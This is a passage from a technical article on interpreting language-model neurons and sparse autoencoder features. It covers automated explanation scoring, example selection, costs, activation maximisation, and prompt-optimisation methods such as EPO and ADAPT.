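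A researcher making a claim about neurons in general should therefore draw a random sample before opening any pages and report every neuron in it, including those without a clear pattern. Neuronpedia has a button that jumps to a random feature, which helps as long as the researcher doesn't keep clicking until something interesting appears. For a claim about one neuron, how the researcher found it doesn't matter, provided the tests use new text.

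## Can language models read the examples in place of people?

Judging by current tests, language models can describe a neuron about as well as a person can, and much faster. When Choi and colleagues had an expert describe 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from their top examples, the expert took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year would need about 14 years to describe all 458,752 neurons, or 29 years to cover both the most positive and the most negative activations. Describing the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest sparse autoencoder would take more than 1,000 years.

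### Explaining, simulating and scoring

OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL introduced the method that these later projects build on. It uses GPT-4 in two roles:

1. The explainer reads a neuron's top examples, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description.
2. The simulator reads the description and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
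3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and showed the explainer the five that most activated each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 texts and the top 20. By the first account, the scan covered only about 3.8 million tokens.

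The next table shows the scoring on a five-token text, with invented activations for a neuron that responds to "bank" when it means the edge of a river. The simulator predicts the activations twice, once from a good description and once from a poor one.

| | The | river | bank | was | muddy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | |
| Predicted from "the word 'bank' in the sense of a riverside" | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
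| Predicted from "rivers" | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

The score is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. For the first description, the averages are 3 and 2, the sum on top is 47, and the two sums of squares are 50 and 46. The score is therefore 47 / √2300, or 0.98. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions half as large would get the same score. A real test pools the tokens from many texts.

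Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the 307,200. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. For a neuron with that score, the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation in its activations. OpenAI also reports that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

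A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator applied a correct description badly, or that the neuron responds to too many things for any short description to fit.

OpenAI also tried a more direct test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs and measures how much the model's predictions change. The test took too much compute to use widely, but according to the course notes, correlation was a reasonable substitute.

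### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, adapted the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2024. They divided their corpus into three equal parts and listed the top examples from each. An explainer read 10 to 20 examples from the first part and wrote a description, then repeated this with other selections of examples. A simulator scored each candidate description on held-out text (the top 20 examples from the second part and five random texts), and the highest-scoring candidate became the neuron's description.

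Neuron 8883 in the last layer shows why it helps to generate several candidate descriptions. Its top examples include English, Russian and Italian text. A description about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, one about capitalised letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one listing the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly, because scoring so many candidates with a large general-purpose model would have been too slow.

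They also trained better explainers by distillation, which means training a model on another model's best outputs. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the best ones, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the improved model's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons. The final explainer has 8 billion parameters, but its descriptions scored higher than those of both the original and the trained GPT-4o-mini. The second round of training helped much less than the first. The published descriptions come from the trained GPT-4o-mini because it could produce them more efficiently with the hardware available.

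On the expert's 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on the third part of the corpus, compared with 0.55 for the expert's. The simulator was trained on similar automated descriptions, which could have given them an advantage, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. Both scores fell, but the automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert wrote roughly three descriptions for each, so the result doesn't show that a single automated description beats a single human one.

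The score for the same descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38 when the simulator changed, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement over OpenAI's 0.151 comes from better descriptions.

In another comparison, a person did slightly better than a language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Delphi, a person's descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features had a median simulation score of 0.36, against 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B's descriptions. The person and the model scored about the same on two simpler tests.

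### Which examples should the explainer see?

The two simpler tests are detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a description and several short texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model decides whether they are the tokens that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

A description can score well on one test and poorly on another. One description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of token, such as "is", but was too vague about the context in which the feature activates on it.

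The Delphi paper used both tests to compare ways of choosing examples for features of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores.

| What the explainer saw | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample of activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
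| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 16 tokens per example | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 32 tokens per example | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 64 tokens per example | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| A random description, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range helps a little on average, and using more than 40 examples has no apparent benefit. These differences are small compared with those between features. With top examples only, for instance, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83.

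The choice of examples can matter much more for a single feature. One feature's top examples are all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A random sample also includes "Buffy", "buffet" and Civil War "buffs", so the feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" more than to an idea. The description written from top examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the one written from the whole range scored 0.95 and 0.93.

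For another feature, the top examples worked better. They are about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. The explainer wrote a vague description from a random sample, about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Neither choice is always better, so a sensible approach is to write one description from each sample and keep the one that scores higher on new text.

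The result for window length applies mainly to features that depend on nearby words. According to the paper, its 32-token examples will probably work badly for features that depend on longer passages. Longer examples would require a more capable explainer or fewer examples per prompt.

The format of the examples matters for weaker explainers. OpenAI put every token on its own line with its activation, for a prompt of about 2,300 tokens. Lee and colleagues instead showed ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which took fewer than 1,000. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the shorter format raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it didn't clearly change the scores but still reduced the cost.

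Newer evaluations often combine top examples with a sample from the rest of the activation range. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the default settings of SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Those settings include importance sampling, which draws examples at random but is more likely to pick some than others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature's activations into quarters and samples from each quarter.

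| | Examples for writing the description | Examples for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 10–20 from the top | top 20, and 5 random texts |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | top 10, and 5 by importance sampling | 2 from the top, 10 by importance sampling, 2 random texts |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 10 from the top, and 5 from each quarter | up to 50 from all four quarters, and 50 inactive texts |

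Not every study does this yet. In a 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues gave the explainer the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature. A few features activated on fewer than ten sentences in the corpus, so their descriptions were based on less evidence.

### What a high score can hide

A test that uses only top examples can't show that a description is too narrow, because it leaves out the texts the description misses. The description about buffers would have looked fine on such a test. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues similarly warn in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) that, for image networks, human evaluations are unreliable when they cover only the highest-activating inputs.

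Descriptions that are too broad are harder to catch. In its July 2024 write-up of the work that became Delphi, EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random inactive texts rarely contain the word. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 50 random texts of 32 tokens each have only about a 15% chance of containing it at all. The description could therefore get a perfect detection score without mentioning "don't" or "won't".

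*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this with harder inactive texts, where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. In the example, these might include texts that use "stop" in other contexts. The study also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so neither tests its own.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even OpenAI's best-rated neuron descriptions were often wrong. It tested the descriptions of roughly 1,800 GPT-2 XL neurons, the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own scores. It used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would activate, and 36% of the predicted activations did not occur (a precision of 0.64).

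*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new texts that should activate a feature, and counted how many did. Eight features had description scores above 0.9 but activated on none of the new texts. The test may be at fault for three of them, because their new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature. Other features had low description scores but responded reliably to new text, and most of these looked understandable to a human reader, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature has no clear meaning.

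### Revising a description in rounds

The explainer in these methods doesn't run experiments, but an agent can write new inputs to test its description and revise it after seeing the activations. OpenAI found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and letting it revise its descriptions raised the scores. MAIA, an agent for image networks, can generate and edit images to test a guess. For artificial neurons with a known function, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people, according to the course notes.

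Liu and colleagues built such an agent for sparse autoencoder features in language models, and its experiments sometimes revealed triggers that were absent from other evidence. One feature did not respond to any single token in the agent's first search, but some tokens activated it when the agent put the word "Despite" before them. For another feature, the strongest token was "endforeach", a keyword that ends a loop in PHP. It ranked first in five of six short templates and second in the other, but it did not appear in Neuronpedia's stored examples.

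A description may score higher after several rounds partly because of the extra attempts. Choi and colleagues raised scores just by sampling more descriptions. Comparing the revised description with the best of an equal number of independent ones would show how much the experiments add.

### Explaining costs more than scanning

Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 to write their descriptions and $5,174 to score them, or a total of 4.6 cents per neuron. Scanning the same model over 100 million tokens costs about $8, including the second run to recover the activations. Writing and scoring the descriptions therefore cost about 2,600 times as much as finding the examples.

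This is mainly because the explainer reads so much text. Each neuron has two lists of examples, and the explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each list, about 23 million in total. At roughly 2,200 tokens per description, it read 50.8 billion tokens, about 500 times as many as the scan processed. Writing one description per list and skipping the scoring would have cost about $640.

The table compares published costs from 2024, converted to 100,000 neurons or features. The Delphi figures for scoring assume 100 test examples per feature.

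| Work | Cost per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Scan of Llama-3.1-8B, 100 million tokens | $2 |
| Delphi, one description | $20 |
| Delphi, scoring by detection | $588 |
| Delphi, scoring by fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation with Llama 70B, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Choi and colleagues, 25 descriptions per list with scores | $4,600 |
| Simulation with Llama 70B, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The $20 is probably too low at the price implied by the scoring figures, about $0.35 per million tokens. Forty examples of 32 tokens contain 1,280 tokens, so reading forty for each of 100,000 features would cost about $44 before adding instructions. Even if writing the descriptions costs $44, testing them by detection costs over ten times as much.

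A cheaper test uses a small model to turn the description and the example texts into vectors, then checks whether the activating texts are closer to the description than the non-activating ones. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores match human ratings less closely. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The test is better for finding bad descriptions to redo than for choosing between two good ones.

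For a small project, none of this matters much. Ten neurons would cost 46 cents at Choi and colleagues' rate.

### Unfinished reasoning in place of a label

Nobody reads every description at this scale, and obvious failures can reach a public website. A normal label on Neuronpedia is short. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 1106 in one autoencoder for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B "instances of the word 'description' or its variations" and lists GPT-4o-mini as the explainer.

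Some pages for features of Gemma 3 27B instead show the explainer's reasoning. In an April 2026 copy of one Neuronpedia page, the explanation field begins with "identifying words" and continues for several hundred words. The text repeats the explainer's instructions, including a 20-word limit, goes through several candidates and stops without a final answer at "Perhaps the simple answer is just the core activity". In a March 2026 copy of another page, the field begins with "what does" and fragments of computer-readable data, followed by a discussion that also ends without a final answer.

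The explainer probably ran out of space before it gave its answer, and the software saved the unfinished text. Both copies also show "No Known Activations", so a reader can't use the page to check the reasoning against the examples.

On a third page, in a copy from July 2026, the reasoning at least leads to a plausible theme. It cites Welsh, Gaelic, Irish and Breton words in the top examples and related tokens that the feature promotes, and suggests that the feature concerns Celtic languages and cultures. A reader could turn this into a label by hand, but a search by meaning may work less well on such text because the field also mentions ideas that the explainer rejected.

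Three pages are too few to show how common the problem is. Anyone with a bulk copy of the labels could count those longer than 20 words. The same check before publication would catch failures like these, but not short labels that are wrong.

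## Can a strongly activating input be generated instead of searched for?

Strongly activating inputs can be generated, and researchers have done this for image networks since 2009. But people learn no more about a neuron from the generated images than from real ones, and in some tests they learn less. For language models, generating readable text that activates a chosen neuron worked poorly until about 2024.

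### Activation maximisation for images

Activation maximisation looks for the input to which a neuron responds most strongly:

x* = argmax a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on the input x, and argmax stands for the x that makes it largest. For an image network, the researcher usually starts with random noise and changes all the pixels a little at a time:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

The gradient, ∇a(x), lists how quickly the activation rises with each pixel, and η is the step size. This procedure, called gradient ascent, leaves the network's weights unchanged.

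If a neuron's activation on a two-pixel image is twice the first pixel minus the second, an image with both pixels at 0.5 gives an activation of 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 along it changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 1.0. In a real network the gradient changes after every step, so gradient ascent takes many steps and can stop at an input that activates the neuron more than similar inputs do but less than some very different input would.

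Without constraints, the generated image tends to look like noise. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which favours images that people can interpret. One common method penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts or rotates the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after small movements build up. Regularisation makes the image clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the image comes from the neuron and how much from the regularisation.

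Unlike a scan, activation maximisation needs no corpus and can produce inputs that no corpus contains. It could also separate features that usually occur together. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face. Photographs rarely show one without the other, but a generated image might contain only eyes.

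### Do generated images help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares how well generated and real images help people predict what activates a feature map in InceptionV1. Participants saw images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with generated images and 92 ± 2% with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. With a single example instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for generated images and 73% for real ones. Experts did no better than lay people.

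This test may favour real images, because the two new images were also photographs and participants could look for a resemblance. The 2021 study used a task that should have suited generated images better. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it, each with a greyish square covering a different part. Participants had to decide which version still activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered. The table shows how often they were right, depending on which images they saw first. The experts in the table were two of the researchers.

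| Images shown | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 68 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Top dataset examples | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Both kinds | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Top dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

Every kind of image helped a little, but generated images had no clear advantage. Even blurring everything except the important patch made no difference, so the task may be hard for reasons that better example images can't fix.

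*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether networks newer than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, are easier to understand. It repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to interpret. Participants who saw real images were right about 80% of the time for every network, and generated images helped less.

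In the same study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that participants' accuracy dropped sharply when the most extreme test images were replaced with ones that had more moderate activations. Top examples had helped participants recognise other extreme cases, but were much less helpful for predicting how the units responded to moderately activating images.

### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent is harder to use on text than on images. An image is still an image after a pixel becomes 1% brighter, but there is no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The model turns each token into a vector, which gradient ascent can change, but the resulting vector almost never matches a real token.

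One can optimise the vectors freely and then replace each with the nearest token's vector, but the resulting text may activate the neuron only weakly. One likely reason is that single neurons don't represent clear-cut units such as words, as Baeumel and colleagues found in BERT, so a neuron's ideal vector may not be close to any token's.

Another approach, Gumbel-softmax, treats each position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens and pushes most of the weight onto one. The weights can change gradually, so gradient ascent works. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) found that short phrases produced this way activated neurons more than the results of a simple corpus search, but the model was small. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) tried to adapt image methods to BERT. According to *Fluent dreaming for language models*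 (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), neither Gumbel-softmax nor replacing vectors with the nearest tokens worked well on BERT.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues, at the research group Confirm Labs, avoid the problem by using only real tokens. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), extends greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find prompts that make chat models produce harmful answers. GCG's prompts are usually gibberish, so EPO also rewards fluency. A prompt's score is

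score = activation − λ × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy measures how surprising the model finds the prompt's tokens on average, and is lower for ordinary text. The number λ sets how much fluency counts. Nobody knows the best λ for a neuron in advance, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible token swap would change the score, and shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
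3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and replace one token in each copy with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, drop all but one prompt and carry on from there, which helps the search to get out of dead ends.
6. Report the prompts on the trade-off frontier, meaning those that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency.

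The estimate in step 2 is

change in score ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where g is the gradient at that position, and e_old and e_new are the vectors of the current token and its replacement. One backward pass through the model gives g, and a multiplication then covers the whole vocabulary. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. That is why step 4 runs the model on the candidates instead of trusting the estimate.

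The next table shows steps 4 and 6 for four prompts that EPO found for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The prompts come from many runs, but the table treats them as if they had competed in a single round.

| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
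| "topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 | 8.13 | 1.60 |
| "number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

Giving fluency more weight changes the best-scoring prompt from the last to the first. All four prompts are on the frontier except the second, which is both less fluent and less activating than the first.

### How the prompts compare with top examples

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on this neuron and compared the generated prompts with its top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for 12-token pieces of the Pile, the generated prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the corpus examples. Less fluent prompts had even higher activations.

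Both methods suggest that the neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples. The generated prompts also show that it responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activate it especially strongly. It may therefore add up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to notice in a corpus where writers normally use only one at a time.

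But a single EPO run can be misleading. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst of the 60 runs to 10.2 in the best. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many unrelated things, so someone who had only the worst run could easily have formed the wrong hypothesis. Higher activations don't guarantee a clear pattern either. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO reached a higher activation than the top corpus example's 4.6, but its prompts included list numbers, the word "depending" and technical terms such as "subsystem", and the researchers could not work out what the neuron does.

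Another test compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher activations than the corpus examples when it could use any text. When it was limited to prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, which covers most ordinary text, it did slightly worse than the corpus examples, so its advantage in this test came from unusual text.

### Newer methods

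*Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied EPO to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, and two later studies tried to improve on it.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested two new versions of EPO on 205 features from Gemma and Llama models. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and suggests new ones. In EPO-Inpainting, a second language model rewrites part of the prompt every 15 rounds but keeps the most strongly activating tokens in place. The table shows how often each method produced a stronger activation than the feature's top corpus example.

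| Method | Features on which it beat the corpus |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the top examples and a description | 17.3% |

These figures probably make the generated prompts look better than they are. The corpus examples came from Neuronpedia, whose scans of Gemma features can be as small as 4.7 million tokens, about a hundredth of the Pythia-12B scan. The comparison also allowed any prompt with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and a prompt near 9 is usually far from natural text.

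Some of the prompts corrected a wrong impression of a feature. One feature's top examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia and responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o was given that description, and the prompts it wrote missed this.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first searches for prompts by building them from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps several separate groups of prompts so that one early success does not displace the rest, then refines the prompts with gradient-based swaps. On 486 Gemma 2 2B features, ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% of features and a higher activation than GCG for 70.4%.

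GCG also did better than EPO in this study, the opposite of what Graham and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from the set-ups. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent attempts and ignored fluency when comparing activations, while Graham's team developed one prompt per GCG run and excluded prompts that were not fluent enough.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that rewarding fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a moderate fluency penalty to GCG did not improve the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. Prompts with higher activations did get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), even when they were gibberish. But the raters could see each feature's description and top examples, so the experiment doesn't show that people could have understood the features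 from the prompts alone.

The study also found that the gradient poorly predicts which swaps will help. Shortlisted tokens with the best estimates were only slightly more likely than the others to improve a prompt, although the few large improvements were concentrated among them. The search is hardest when a feature responds to just one token in the vocabulary, because nothing raises the activation until that token appears. A corpus search avoids this problem if the token is common enough.

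### What generating costs compared with scanning

EPO needs a separate run for each neuron, while one scan of the dataset covers all of them. With the settings above, a run processes 300 × 256 × 12 tokens, or about 922,000. Computing the gradients is equivalent to processing about 86,000 more, for a total of roughly 1 million. The scan behind the Pythia-12B examples processed 500 million tokens, so it took about as much computation as 500 runs of EPO.

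The next table converts this to dollars at $1.79 per A100-hour, assuming both methods use the GPU as efficiently as the fast Llama-3-8B scan did.

| Neurons | EPO, one run each | One scan of 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.06 | $31 |
| 10 | $0.63 | $31 |
| 500 | $32 | $31 |
| All 737,280 | $47,000 | $31 |

EPO is much cheaper than a scan for a few neurons, but its results vary so much that one run is rarely enough. With 60 runs per neuron, the scan is cheaper for nine or more neurons. A smaller scan of 20 million tokens costs about $1.25, and EPO loses its price advantage over it at 20 neurons, even with one run each. If somebody has already published a scan, looking up the examples is free.

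The measured times are in a similar range. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds per run on an A6000, a cheaper GPU than the A100. At that speed, one run for every neuron in Pythia-12B would take 4.7 years on one GPU. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on an A40, but the model is much smaller.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that scanning becomes prohibitively expensive when a researcher wants to study something other than a ready-made set of features, such as a new direction or a combination of several features. This claim seems too strong for Gemma 2 2B, because running the model on 100 million tokens should take less than an hour on an A100 and cost under $2. Generation has an advantage for combinations that hardly ever occur in a corpus. When Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets together, it produced a prompt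 containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

### When generated inputs add something

For most neurons, it makes sense to look at the top examples first and generate inputs only if those examples leave a question unanswered.

Generated prompts can help test whether a hypothesis about a neuron is too narrow. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make the model predict "dog", they rejected every prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise the search would have repeated the word. The same method works for neurons. If a neuron seems to respond to the word "example", a researcher can ban that word and run the search again. If the new prompts contain "i.e." and "ejemplo" and activate the neuron almost as strongly, the hypothesis should be about introducing examples in general. Unlike writing test sentences by hand, this search doesn't require the researcher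 to think of the right alternative.

Generation can also find triggers that the corpus lacks, such as a rare misspelling or an unusual combination of phrases. Before adding one to a neuron's description, the researcher should test it in several ordinary sentences. If the neuron still activates, the trigger is probably real. If the neuron activates only on the generated prompt, the cause may be an odd mixture of tokens that nobody would write.

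Finally, a researcher can use generated prompts to check how close the highest activation in the corpus is to the highest one attainable. If fluent prompts go well beyond the corpus maximum, the scan has probably missed a stronger trigger, and a larger or more varied corpus may be worth scanning. If only gibberish exceeds it, the gap matters less for understanding what the neuron does on ordinary text. If nothing exceeds it, that is weaker evidence, because the search may have got stuck. It's worth trying at least a few dozen runs from different starting prompts before concluding that the top corpus examples are close to the highest attainable activation.
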